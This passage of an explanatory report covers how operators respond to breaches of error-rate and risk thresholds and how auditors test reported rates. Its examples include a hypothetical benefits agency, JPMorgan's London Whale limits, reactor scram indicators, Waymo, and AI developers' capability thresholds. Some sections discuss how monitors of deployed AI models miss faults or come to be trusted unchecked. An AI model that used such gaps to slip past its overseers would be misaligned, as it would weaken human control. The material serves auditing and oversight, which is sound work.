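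Small services have the opposite problem. With ten requests an hour and a 0.1% limit, one failure is 13.9% of the failures allowed for the month. Google suggests adding artificial requests, but warns that successful ones can hide the failures of real users. The agency's error-free renewals would hide failures in much the same way. Google also suggests monitoring several small services together, but warns that the combined figure may hide a complete failure of one service.

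### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a single look at the data. Suppose the agency's error rate is exactly 2%, the maximum allowed, and it tests each week's results separately with a method that gives a false alarm one time in 20. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. An operator can use this to dismiss a real alarm as the result of looking too often.

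Sequential tests solve the problem by keeping the total chance of a false alarm under a set figure however often someone looks. The version that Timans and colleagues use works like a series of bets that the system is over its limit. The bettor starts with one unit of money. After each audited case, the bettor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (*z* − 0.02)

where *z* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, each error multiplies the money by 1.49 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.99. At an error rate of exactly 2% the bet is fair, so the money should not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the rate is above 2%.

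During the fault, a typical week of 100 audits, with three errors, increases the money by about 25%. The money reaches the required 20 units in about 14 weeks. The ordinary interval takes 12 weeks to detect the fault, so the agency waits roughly two weeks longer in exchange for being able to look at any time. Requiring 1,000 units instead would cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% and raise the wait to 32 weeks.

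This calculation assumes that the betting starts when the fault does. Each week without the fault shrinks the bettor's money by almost half, so after a year without it, the bettor would need about three years of the fault to win back what was lost. Cao uses a version that never lets the stake for the next bet fall below one unit, which is another form of the CUSUM's floor at zero.

Some tests have the same weakness by design. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that raises an alarm when the average risk since deployment is demonstrably above the original risk plus a tolerance. If the agency's system had run normally for a year before the fault began, that average would take 53 faulty weeks to exceed 2%, even with perfect information.

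Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is a method that needs fewer human checks. Another AI model judges a large number of cases, and people check a few to correct its bias. If the model marks 2.4% of decisions as wrong, but undercounts errors by one per hundred decisions in the human-checked sample, the estimate becomes 3.4%. The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the model is a poor judge, though a poor judge saves less time. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses no human labels to monitor models that keep updating themselves. Zhang and colleagues object that methods without labels depend on assumptions that are hard to verify.

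Cao shows how much time an operator could save by varying the size of the audit. Any rule that decides what to check from earlier audit results alone has to wait for its next audited case and then gather evidence. At one audit per 100 decisions, that wait is at most about 100 decisions. If the agency then audited everything, the betting test would need roughly 1,350 more decisions, which the system makes in less than a week. At a constant 100 audits a week, gathering the same evidence takes 14 weeks. Cao's result is a limit that no rule of this kind can beat, but whether any rule reaches it is an open question. To audit everything, the agency would also have to find reviewers at short notice.

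### Alarms that never stop

A guarantee against false alarms depends on assumptions that can fail badly on real data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached a sequential monitor to forecasting models on five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic. The monitor assumes its scores are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Under that assumption, about 7 of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm. All 135 did, and each raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. On artificial data that met the assumption, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm.

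Uncorrupted data can still contain real changes, so some of the alarms may have been right. But a follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), identified a cause of alarms that doesn't involve any change. Each forecast covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so successive scores mostly repeated the same information. In a simulation where nothing was wrong, this overlap raised the number of runs with alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th score on the real streams greatly reduced the alarms, though about a quarter of the runs still had one.

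The agency could make the same mistake. Each four-week average shares three weeks of data with the previous week's average, so a sequential test that treated each average as new evidence would count each bad week four times. The test should use individual cases or separate weekly counts.

These experiments tested whether scores had changed, not whether an error rate exceeded a limit, and they covered one method of updating forecasts. Tests of the limit also have trouble with uneven data. The tests of Timans and colleagues and of Cao assume that the expected error rate, given what has happened so far, stays within the limit at every moment. A system that averages 1% but has occasional weeks at 4% violates this assumption, so an alarm would be correct even though the system's yearly average is within the limit.

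Monitors can also miss a change when the system adapts to it. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change and looked for alarms soon afterwards. A detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the errors of the original, fixed model, but in none when it monitored the errors of the model that kept correcting itself. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild changes and raises alarms for severe ones. This should reduce unnecessary alarms, but the auditor needs to know what counts as mild and whether many mild changes could add up to a fault.

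Two monitors of the same model can also give different results because they measure different things. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, followed models that predict which American mortgages borrowers will pay off early. One statistic tracked whether the predicted number was right, and for the regularly retrained model it was above its alarm level in 69 of 116 months. Another tested whether the link between the model's scores and early repayment had weakened, and it never reached its alarm level. Xu would respond to an alarm from the first by adjusting the predicted level and to an alarm from the second by reviewing the model. An operator that chose afterwards which of the two could trigger a halt could nearly always justify continuing to run the model.

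The phrase "5% false alarms" needs checking because its meaning depends on the rule. For Xu's second statistic, it means the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. For another of Xu's rules, which starts afresh every month to catch recent changes, it guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average.

### The case for a slower rule

Rules that detect faults quickly also react to noise. Google calculates that a ten-minute window could produce 144 alerts a day for a service that still meets its monthly target. If every alert required a halt, the operator would soon look for a way to weaken the rule, and users might well support the change.

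Halts also hurt people. Timans and colleagues mention stopped production lines and lenders that refuse every loan by default. If the agency halts its whole system for a week and has no staff to take over, 10,000 people wait longer for a decision. A week of the fault causes 200 extra wrong decisions, so a needless week-long halt does as much harm as a week of undetected fault if waiting a week is one-fiftieth as bad as a wrong decision. If the agency halts only self-employed claims, 1,000 people wait, and the harms are equal if waiting a week is one-fifth as bad as a wrong decision.

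An automatic response can do more damage than the problem that triggered it. In Han and Qu's experiment, each alarm made the forecasting system adapt more aggressively and partly reset itself. During one disturbance in the weather data, these responses, mainly the reset, made one model's error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor and caused the other two models to break down completely.

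These are good reasons to require strong evidence before a full halt, but they don't justify slow detection. With the same audits, the CUSUM chart detected the fault more than twice as fast as the confidence-interval rule and rarely raised false alarms. An operator that prefers the slower rule should be able to say how many needless halts it expects to avoid, and how many wrong decisions it will accept in exchange.

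## Checking what happened between the breach and the halt

The benefits agency's rule registers a breach after the third faulty week, but somebody still has to act on it. Each week of delay adds another 300 wrong decisions.

Suppose the agency's managers order a four-week review to check the figure. This is reasonable, since figures are sometimes wrong. But the system makes 1,200 wrong decisions during the review, which is 800 more than normal and exceeds the 900 it made before the rule was triggered.

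A review is only one of the ways in which a known breach can fail to stop a system:

| What the agency does about the breach | What follows if the fault is still there |
|---|---|
| Reviews the figure for four weeks | 1,200 wrong decisions during the review, 800 above normal |
| Raises the limit to 3% for the time being | The rate settles at exactly 3.0%, which does not exceed the new limit |
| Replaces the measure, for instance by leaving out errors that staff correct within 14 days | The reported rate falls to 1.8% |
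| Halts only part of the affected work | The rate can drop below 2% while the fault continues in the rest |
| Halts, then restarts with an empty four-week window | 1,200 more wrong decisions before anyone reads the rate again |

A partial halt is often the best response, because the system can keep deciding the 9,000 claims that the fault doesn't affect. But the halt has to cover every claim that the fault does affect. Suppose the agency has noticed the errors only among self-employed people who apply online. They make 600 of the 1,000 self-employed claims each week, and the agency gives those 600 to staff. The system still decides the other 400 and gets 84 of them wrong. With the 90 errors among everyone else, that makes 174 errors in 9,400 claims, or 1.85%. This ends the breach, but 400 people a week still face a 21% chance of a wrong decision. An auditor can catch this by calculating the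 error rate for the claims most similar to the halted ones that the system still decides.

Restarts are harder to judge, because there is a good reason to clear the old weeks out of the window. If the agency has really repaired the fault, leaving four faulty weeks in the window would put the agency in breach again at the end of the first good week, with a rate of 2.5%. Clearing the window becomes a problem when the agency then waits for four new weeks before it reads the rate. It doesn't need to wait, because 300 errors in the first week would be enough to show that the fault remains.

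These delays can also repeat while the agency truthfully says that it acts on every breach. If the agency refills the window for four weeks, reviews the new breach for four more, halts the system for one week and starts again, the faulty system runs for eight weeks out of every nine.

An auditor can ask for five dates: when the rate first exceeded the limit, when someone with the power to halt the system learned of it, when that person decided what to do, when the halt took effect, and when the system restarted. For each gap between these dates, the auditor should find out whether the operator spent the time changing the system or changing the rule.

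### JPMorgan: a higher limit and a new model

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, spent the first months of 2012 changing the rule. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work roughly like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, and the press called its head trader the "London Whale" because his trades were so large. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), for which investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents. The London traders and their managers refused to be interviewed, so the report's account of their side comes from emails and recorded calls.

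The bank limited this kind of trading partly by capping its "value at risk", an estimate, at 95% confidence, of the most a portfolio will lose in a day. The limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. This control has the same parts as an error-rate threshold: a calculated figure, a limit announced beforehand and people who have to act when the figure exceeds it.

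On January 16 the portfolio pushed both figures over their limits, and they stayed there for four days. Notices went to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and other senior managers. The investment office's chief risk officer asked his staff what had caused the breach, how they would resolve it and by when. Staff in London replied that a new model, then in the last stages of approval, would lower the portfolio's figure from about $96 million to about $70 million.

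The risk officer passed this on to his superior as the more important of two remedies, the other being trades that offset the risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no significant step the bank took to lower the figure other than changing the model.

The new model was not ready, so the bank raised its limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer each replied "I approve" to an email on January 23. Dimon later told investigators he normally made such decisions in seconds, on the advice of his risk staff. The investment office's own limit rose to $105 million, and the office exceeded that too within days.

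The bank approved the new model on January 30 and applied it to figures from January 27. This cut the investment office's value at risk for that day from $132 million under the old model to $66 million, which ended the breach without the traders selling anything.

When the model changed, someone recommended lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million, but the bank didn't change it. Even the lower limit would have allowed $66 million. If a new model halves the figure, the limit should also be halved, to $47.5 million, and the office would have remained in breach. (The benefits agency's 14-day rule needed the same correction.) According to the bank's numbers, by April 6 the old model would have shown $192 million, about twice the original limit, while the new one showed $68 million.

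The portfolio meanwhile tripled, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. These figures are the net amounts the contracts insured, which are far larger than what the bank stood to lose. Dimon told Congress that the new model had "allowed them to take more risk".

### The bank's account of the model

JPMorgan denied that it had changed the model to give the traders more room. Its analysts had concluded that the old model overstated the risk and had started work on a replacement in the autumn, months before the breach. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update*, a set of slides from its internal inquiry, notes that an independent Model Review Group approved the new model. The slides also disclose that management raised the limit because it expected the new model to give a lower figure.

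The investigators' evidence about how the model was approved makes the first defence hard to accept. A new model normally runs beside the old one for several months so that staff can look into any differences, but this one did not. The review group found operational and mathematical problems and asked for plans to fix them, which nobody completed. The trading manager in London told the model's developer to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers, and the bank has since acknowledged some evidence that they hurried as a result. In May the bank discovered that the model relied on error-prone manual data entry and had mistakes in its formulas, and it went back to the old model.

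People at the bank probably wanted both a better model and a lower number. Whatever their motives, the bank fails the test for a legitimate change of definition because of the timing. Its managers knew while they were in breach that the change would lower the portfolio's figure by an estimated 44%, and they treated that as the way to end the breach.

It does only moderately better on independence. The reviewers worked in a separate part of the bank, but according to CFO's account of the bank's own inquiry, some risk managers inside the investment office did not feel independent enough to challenge how the office worked.

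### Limits that were only prompts for discussion

Value at risk was one of five measures the investment office used, and the portfolio exceeded the limits on all of them. Between January 1 and April 30 the office recorded more than 330 breaches. One limit was on how much the portfolio would gain or lose from a very small change in the price of credit. The portfolio reached twice that limit in January, nearly four times by early February, and more than eleven times by mid-April.

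Staff disregarded this limit because they thought the measure was crude. It assumed that the price of insuring a company moves by the same amount for every kind of company, when it usually moves more for riskier ones. Their criticism was reasonable, but the bank's investment banking arm already used a version that allowed for the difference, and the investment office produced its own in April, when senior managers needed it for a call with investors.

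Dimon and his colleagues told the Senate investigators that the office's limits were never "hard stops" and were meant to prompt discussion and analysis. That policy is defensible, because a limit may be badly set and a bank forced to sell at once can get a terrible price. But the investigators found that staff discussed how high to reset the limits and whether to replace the measures, and hardly discussed the trades that had caused the breaches. An auditor who is told that a threshold is meant to prompt discussion can ask for the minutes to see what people discussed.

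The office also had limits on actual losses over one day, five days and twenty days, each set at $70 million. In calculating the five-day loss, the bank left out any day that had already broken the one-day limit, reasoning that counting it again would be a "double-penalty". Suppose a portfolio loses $80 million on Monday and $65 million over the rest of the week. Its five-day loss is $145 million, but the bank's method counts only $65 million, which is within the limit. An examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the investment office's main regulator, wrote that the method made no sense. Losses in late March broke the five-day limit anyway, but the breach triggered no automatic response.

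In February, another measure estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year. The office's head of market risk dismissed the figure as "garbage". The estimate must have matched the eventual loss partly by luck, but it shows what a review of the breach in February might have found.

### Stopping the trading and keeping the positions

Ina Drew, the head of the investment office, halted trading on March 23, 67 days after the first breach of the value-at-risk limits, telling the traders to "put phones down". The day before, the portfolio had broken a limit she considered especially important.

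Her order stopped new trades but left the existing positions in place, and the portfolio stayed over that same limit until the end of April. The bank initially reported a first-quarter loss of $719 million, then raised it by $660 million to about $1.4 billion. More than 75% of the $6.2 billion loss therefore came after March, when the traders had already stopped.

In Drew's defence, a complete halt was no longer easy. The largest position equalled ten to fifteen days of all trading in that market, so selling it quickly would have driven the price against the bank. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) reports that other investors knew what the bank held and traded against it while it spent the rest of the year selling. In January the portfolio had been a third of the size and had lost about $100 million. Each week of delay made a halt more expensive, which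 gave managers a stronger reason not to order one.

The bank disclosed both the breaches and the new model in its routine reports to the Comptroller's office, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that anyone at the office asked about either at the time. Zeissler and colleagues record that regulators in the United States and Britain later fined the bank a total of $1.02 billion. In a January 2013 statement quoted by ABF Journal (2013), the bank said that Dimon bore ultimate responsibility and had "responded forcefully" once he knew how serious the problem was.

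JPMorgan responded by adding limits and reporting breaches to more people. The investment office now had 260 limits, and any breach that exceeded 30% or lasted three days or more had to be reported to the chief executive and several other senior managers. The Senate investigators doubted that this would help, since the office had ignored five measures and Dimon had already received the January notices. They proposed that whoever learns of a breach should have to investigate its cause, and that the bank should shrink the position within a few days without raising the limit. Their rule would have prevented what happened in January, but it would also have kept the bank from raising a limit that was too low.

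### Reactor shutdowns that count against the plant

At a nuclear power plant, a halt can count as a bad result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, assesses plants partly by their number of unplanned "scrams", or emergency shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, about a year of normal running. Some scrams are automatic, and in others a person in the control room decides to shut the reactor down.

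When the NRC introduced the indicator in 2000, people in the industry objected to counting manual scrams. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) describes their worry that this would send the wrong message to managers and control-room staff, and might lead to bad decisions when an emergency called for a manual scram. An operator who knows that a shutdown will spoil the plant's record might wait longer to see whether the problem goes away. The notice presents this as a possibility and mentions no actual case.

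Leaving manual scrams out of the count would have created a different problem, because someone who saw an automatic scram coming could shut the reactor down by hand first to keep the shutdown from being counted.

The NRC instead agreed to test an indicator that would count any unplanned shutdown, however it began, that took the reactor out of operation within 15 minutes of the first step. Twelve groups of volunteers, with 21 reactors in total, were to report monthly data from October 2000 to March 2001. The NRC planned to compare the new counts with the old ones and judge whether the new indicator would reduce unintended consequences without adding others.

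The pilot was carefully designed in most respects, since it produced figures under both definitions for the same period. But the NRC kept assessing the volunteers on the old indicator and applied no threshold to the new one. Staff who hesitated to order a scram because it would count had the same reason to hesitate during the test. The pilot could show whether the two definitions gave different totals, but it could hardly show whether the new one would change behaviour. The 15-minute rule might also have encouraged slower shutdowns, which the pilot would not have revealed because the new indicator carried no consequences.

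The alternative did not replace the original indicator. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, confirms that the main indicator still counts every unplanned scram, manual or automatic. The NRC did replace a companion indicator, which had counted scrams where the plant also lost its normal means of removing heat. After another pilot test in 2002, the NRC switched in 2007 to counting "unplanned scrams with complications".

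A third indicator covers large reductions in power that stop short of a full shutdown. The industry's reporting guideline treats a reduction as unplanned only if it begins within 72 hours of finding the problem. This is sensible, because a plant that has had three days to prepare is doing something closer to planned maintenance. But it also means that a plant that finds a fault on Monday morning can avoid counting the reduction by waiting until Thursday afternoon. An auditor could list the time between discovery and reduction for every case and look for a cluster just after 72 hours. A cluster would not prove that anyone had waited on purpose, because some repairs take three days to arrange, but the auditor would know which cases to examine.

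The piloted indicator covered the previous four quarters, so a shutdown stayed in the count after the reactor restarted. This works better than emptying the window at a restart. If the reactor had run for fewer than 2,400 hours in those quarters, the NRC would display no rate, because a single shutdown in so few hours could take the plant over the threshold. The plant would still have to report the number of shutdowns and the hours, so anyone worried about a restarted reactor could check those.

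In April 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed dropping the count of scrams with complications. Riti argues that the count only relabels some of the events in the main indicator, that NRC inspectors already follow up every unplanned scram, and that the count's threshold identifies unusual plants but doesn't measure risk. Plant operators also keep asking what counts as a complication. Half of the eight formal questions about the indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

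Those objections are reasonable, and the inspections would continue. But the main indicator counts smooth and troubled shutdowns alike, so without the companion count no published indicator would separate them. The companion count also makes a precautionary scram look less damning, because an early, clean shutdown adds only to the main count. The industry raised the concern in 2000, so it should want to keep that distinction somewhere.

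### Waymo and the school buses

In Austin, Texas, the city's school district asked Waymo for a partial halt and did not get it. Waymo runs driverless taxis there, and in autumn 2025 the district recorded them repeatedly driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. The district had counted 19 cases by the time it wrote to Waymo that November, including some after Waymo said it had updated its software. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, until the company could show that it had fixed the problem.

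Waymo declined. In December it issued a recall, but this was a software update that didn't interrupt service. The district reported further violations afterwards. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that, overall, its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did.

Both sides' figures could be correct. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone does not appear in crash statistics, so the company's crash record could stay excellent however often this happened. The district was measuring that particular fault, and it asked for a halt during the hours when the fault occurred.

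Waymo could have made a better argument than citing its average. If its cars really are that much safer for pedestrians, taking them off the road for several hours a day could increase the danger, because some passengers would ride with human drivers instead, and those drivers also illegally pass school buses. Settling this would require comparing how often each kind of driver illegally passes a stopped bus, per bus encountered. Even without that comparison, the district knew that violations had continued after a claimed repair, which is a good reason to halt service during the affected hours until the company can show that the next repair has worked.

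### Capability thresholds at AI developers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models also declare thresholds, but for capability rather than error rates. These thresholds describe what a model would have to be able to do, such as carry out serious cyberattacks, before the company must add safeguards or stop. They have no error count, denominator or window. But as with an error threshold, there is a gap between the first sign of a crossing and the company's response.

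On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1 it formally found that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its cyber abilities.

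The 25 days in between were like a review period, except that OpenAI restricted some of the work while the question was still open. The benefits agency could do the same by having staff handle self-employed claims during its four-week review. The date of the finding alone doesn't show that anything stopped. In OpenAI's case, the formal finding led to conditions on who could use the model for what. Whether those conditions were enough depends on the safeguards, which an auditor would have to test separately.

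An earlier dispute was about the wording of the trigger. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical, as a precaution. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no sign that the model had that ability.

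If the text allows that interpretation, OpenAI followed its rule. But outsiders learned of the interpretation only after the release, and from OpenAI, which benefited from it. An operator that interprets its own trigger during a dispute has much the same freedom as one that redefines an error after seeing the error rate. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by publishing its interpretation and the reason for it before releasing the model.

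In its earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. In the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, it dropped that promise for cases where it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that pausing while others continued would let companies with weaker protections set the pace of development and might make the world less safe.

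That argument has some merit, because one company's pause does not remove the danger if a rival builds the same model a few months later. But competitors existed when the company made the original pledge, and a promise to stop matters most when the company has a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic at least announced the change, so nobody has to discover it by comparing figures, as people had to with JPMorgan's model. An auditor should still record that the company wrote both the old rule and the new one, and judge its later conduct against each.

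## Testing a reported error rate

An auditor who suspects a problem, or who only wants to know whether a good figure is true, can test the reported rate in five steps:

1. Recompute the rate from the raw records, using the definition that applied before the fault.
2. Account for the difference between that rate and the reported one, line by line.
3. Have people who don't know what the system decided judge a random sample of cases again.
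4. Look for values bunched just inside a limit.
5. Compare the error count with complaints, appeals and court rulings.

Recomputing and reconciling show how the operator handled the errors it knew about. Judging cases again and checking appeals can also reveal errors it missed.

### Recomputing the rate

Suppose the benefits agency reports an error rate of 1.8% for one of the faulty weeks. The auditor asks for one row per claim, with the date of the decision, any later correction, and every status the claim has had. Many databases keep only the latest status, so if staff marked a claim as an error on Tuesday and reclassified it on Friday, a copy made the following week may not show the error.

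The auditor should first try to reproduce the 1.8% using the agency's current rules. If that fails, either the records are incomplete or the agency has described its rules wrongly. There is little point in continuing until someone finds out which.

It also helps to compare the number of rows with a count from another source, such as the number of decision letters the agency sent. If it sent 10,000 letters but hands over only 9,700 rows, the missing 300 could include every error.

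The auditor then applies the definition from before the fault, which gives 300 errors in 10,000 claims, or 3%. If nobody wrote that definition down, the auditor has to work it out from how staff classified claims in earlier weeks.

### Reconciling the two figures

The next step is a table that starts from the recomputed rate and makes one change at a time until it arrives at the reported rate:

| Change | Errors | Cases | Rate |
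|---|---|---|---|
| None (original definition) | 300 | 10,000 | 3.00% |
| Leave out errors filed as "incomplete information from claimant" | 200 | 10,000 | 2.00% |
| Count 500 renewals as cases | 200 | 10,500 | 1.90% |
| Leave out 11 errors, for no reason anyone can give | 189 | 10,500 | 1.80% |

The filing rule lowers the rate by one percentage point, and the renewals lower it by a tenth of a point. The auditor should therefore spend most of the available time on the filing rule, first finding out when and why the agency adopted it and who approved it.

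The unexplained errors need their own line, because an operator may be tempted to spread them over the other lines. Eleven unexplained errors could come from an honest mistake, such as a lost batch. If a similar discrepancy appears every week and always lowers the reported rate, it is probably not an honest mistake.

The order of the lines slightly affects how much each one changes the rate. If the auditor adds the renewals first, they lower the rate by 0.14 points and the filing rule lowers it by 0.95. Neither order is more correct, but the auditor should use the same one each time.

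Researchers did something similar with hospital records in New Zealand, where the government announced in 2009 that 95% of emergency department patients should leave the department within six hours. For *New Zealand's emergency department target* (2017), Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues used records from four hospitals for 2006 to 2012 to calculate the length of stay in two ways. The first was the stay the hospitals reported. The second also included time in short-stay units, where a hospital can keep patients for further care or observation after they leave the emergency department.

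The reported stay fell at all four hospitals after the target began, and it kept falling in 2011 and 2012. The total stay fell only from 2008 to 2010, so the early improvement was real, but the later one largely reflected greater use of short-stay units. That may still have helped some patients, since a bed there can be better than a trolley in a corridor. But anyone who looked only at the reported figure would have thought patients were still getting through the hospital faster.

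### Judging cases again without the system's answer

To find errors that nobody at the agency noticed, the auditor gives reviewers a random sample of claims to decide from scratch. The reviewers should see the documents the system had, but not its decision or the status staff later gave the claim.

The sample should include claims that the agency excluded from its count and claims that an automatic monitor cleared. Many operators use such a monitor to pick out suspicious results for people to check. If the agency checks only the decisions that its monitor flags, a wrong decision that the monitor clears counts as correct.

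In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), AI governance consultant Leigh Coney warns that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so they are least likely to notice its rare mistakes. Coney recommends regularly sampling the cases that the monitor cleared and reviewing them "as though the system had said nothing". The reviewers should not be the people who handle the alerts, who are under time pressure and have already learned to trust the monitor. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure how well the method works, but it is hard to see how else an operator could find errors in cases that nobody has looked at.

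Coney also suggests recording how often people check the monitor's confident results and how often those checks change the outcome. If people stop making changes, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. The auditor can slip in some claims with known errors to find out which.

The auditor should mix excluded, cleared and ordinary claims before giving them to reviewers. Reviewers who see only disputed claims will soon guess what the auditor suspects. Mixing the claims also prevents the bias in the SNAP reviews, where staff rechecked only the errors.

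Reviewers make mistakes too, and these can greatly distort the measured error rate when real errors are rare. Suppose the system's true error rate is 1.8%, and reviewers catch every real error but also wrongly reject 1% of the correct decisions. They will find an error rate of about 2.8%, so an agency that met its 2% limit will appear to have exceeded it. It is therefore worth having two people judge each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

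### How many cases to check

If the agency reports 1.8% and the true rate is 3%, the auditor has to detect a difference of 1.2 percentage points. In a sample of 400 claims, the 95% margin around 1.8% is 1.3 points either way, so even if 3% of the sample were wrong, the agency could attribute the difference to chance. In a sample of 1,000, the margin is 0.8 points, so a 3% error rate would contradict the reported rate.

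A sample of 1,000 claims is usually enough to show that a reported error rate of 1.8% is wrong when the true rate is 3%. However, about a quarter of such samples would contain 26 errors or fewer, which is within the margin of error around 1.8%, so the auditor would miss the misstatement. To catch it 19 times out of 20, the auditor would need about 2,000 claims. If each claim takes half an hour to review, one reviewer needs 500 hours for 1,000 claims, and a second reviewer doubles the total.

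Sampling only the excluded claims requires checking far fewer claims than sampling all of them. Suppose the agency filed 125 claims that week as "incomplete information from claimant", and 100 of them were errors. A random sample of 1,000 from all 10,000 claims would include only 12 or 13 of the 125. If the auditor instead draws 40 claims from the 125 and finds 32 wrong, the estimated error rate is 80%, plus or minus 12 percentage points.

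At the bottom of that range, the pile still contains about 85 errors. With the 189 that the agency reports, the total is 274, or 2.7% of the original 10,000 claims. The auditor has shown that the week's rate was above 2% by reading 40 files, which takes one person about 20 hours. The margin of 12 points matters little because the pile has only 125 claims, and 12% of that is 15 claims, or 0.15% of the week's total.

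This method finds only the exclusions the auditor knows about. Errors that nobody has noticed are among the roughly 9,700 claims the agency counts as correct, and checking those is expensive. If the auditor reviews 300 of them and finds no errors, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% are wrong. That could still mean about 97 errors, which is about as many as the agency makes in a normal week.

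A sensible plan is to review a few dozen claims from each excluded pile and use the rest of the budget to review claims that the agency counts as correct. The auditor then has to weight each result by the size of its pile. Adding the two samples above without weighting them would give 32 errors in 340 claims, or 9.4%, which is not the error rate for either pile or for all the claims together.

### Values bunched at a limit

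Some rules set a limit for each case, such as a maximum time or amount. If people alter cases to meet the limit, there may be more values than expected just under it and fewer just over it.

One example is the eight-minute response target for English ambulance services. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found that staff at one service had "corrected" longer times to less than eight minutes. A reanalysis of data from every ambulance service in England showed that around a third had made such corrections (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*).

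Normally, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly as the times get longer, but at some services it jumped at eight minutes. The inspectorate fitted a line to the number of calls with times from 7:01 to 8:00, then extended it to predict the number from 8:01 to 9:00.

Suppose a service records 60, 58, 56, 54, 52 and 50 calls in the last six ten-second intervals before eight minutes. The line predicts 48, 46, 44, 42, 40 and 38 for the next six, a total of 258 calls. If the service recorded only 150, 108 are missing. In most cases where the inspectorate judged the jump significant, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time.

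The method probably exaggerates the number of missing calls, because the minute used to fit the line includes any calls that staff moved. It is better at showing that something happened at eight minutes than at measuring how much. The inspectorate estimated that even the largest corrections had added at most 6% to reported performance, which had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Altered times therefore don't explain most of the improvement.

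One service's recorded times had spikes at every whole minute, not just at eight, because staff had entered many of them by hand and rounded to the nearest minute. An auditor who finds a spike at a limit should check for spikes at other round numbers before suspecting anyone.

Some kinds of gaming leave no spike. In 2006, after whistleblowers came forward at one service, an audit found that six of the 31 services had failed to record times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and others had not synchronised the switchboard's clock with the paramedics'. If a service starts every clock 30 seconds late, all its recorded times get shorter and the curve stays smooth. Reclassifying late calls as less urgent leaves too few calls beyond eight minutes but no surplus before it.

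The problem could also continue after it was found. The inspectorate had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders. A later audit found that control-room staff there had changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectorate's report.

### Four hours in the emergency department

The hospital target looks similar on a chart but is harder to interpret. From January 2005, 98% of patients in English emergency departments had to leave within four hours. Locker and Mason (2005), in *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*, asked major departments for data on each new patient in April 2004, when the original version of the target applied. Because the data included each patient's time, researchers could look at the whole distribution, not just the share above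 four hours.

National statistics for 2007–08 show a large spike in patients leaving A&E just before the four-hour limit. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* reports that hospitals dealt with about 6% of patients in the last ten minutes, and that at nine hospital trusts the share was 9% or more. Mooney, writing in Public Finance, says the share ranged from zero to 15% in different places and that three-quarters of patients left within three hours. If hospitals just met the 98% target, another 23% left during the fourth hour, an average of 3.8% every ten minutes. The 6% figure for the last ten minutes is more than one and a half times that average.

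There was also a spike at zero minutes, unrelated to the four-hour limit. Straight Statistics attributes it to patients whom hospitals admitted immediately and to some data quality problems.

The spike at four hours could come from false times, or from patients who really did leave then because staff hurried to meet the target. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used the bunching to estimate the target's effects and found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, doctors gave more intensive treatment and admitted more people, and mortality fell by 14%. If these estimates are right, the target did some good even though it produced a suspicious spike.

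An auditor can therefore use a spike to decide where to look for further evidence. For an emergency department, the auditor could check when the ward's own computer recorded the patient's arrival. If the department recorded that a patient left after 3 hours and 58 minutes but the ward recorded an arrival an hour later, someone should find out where the patient was in between.

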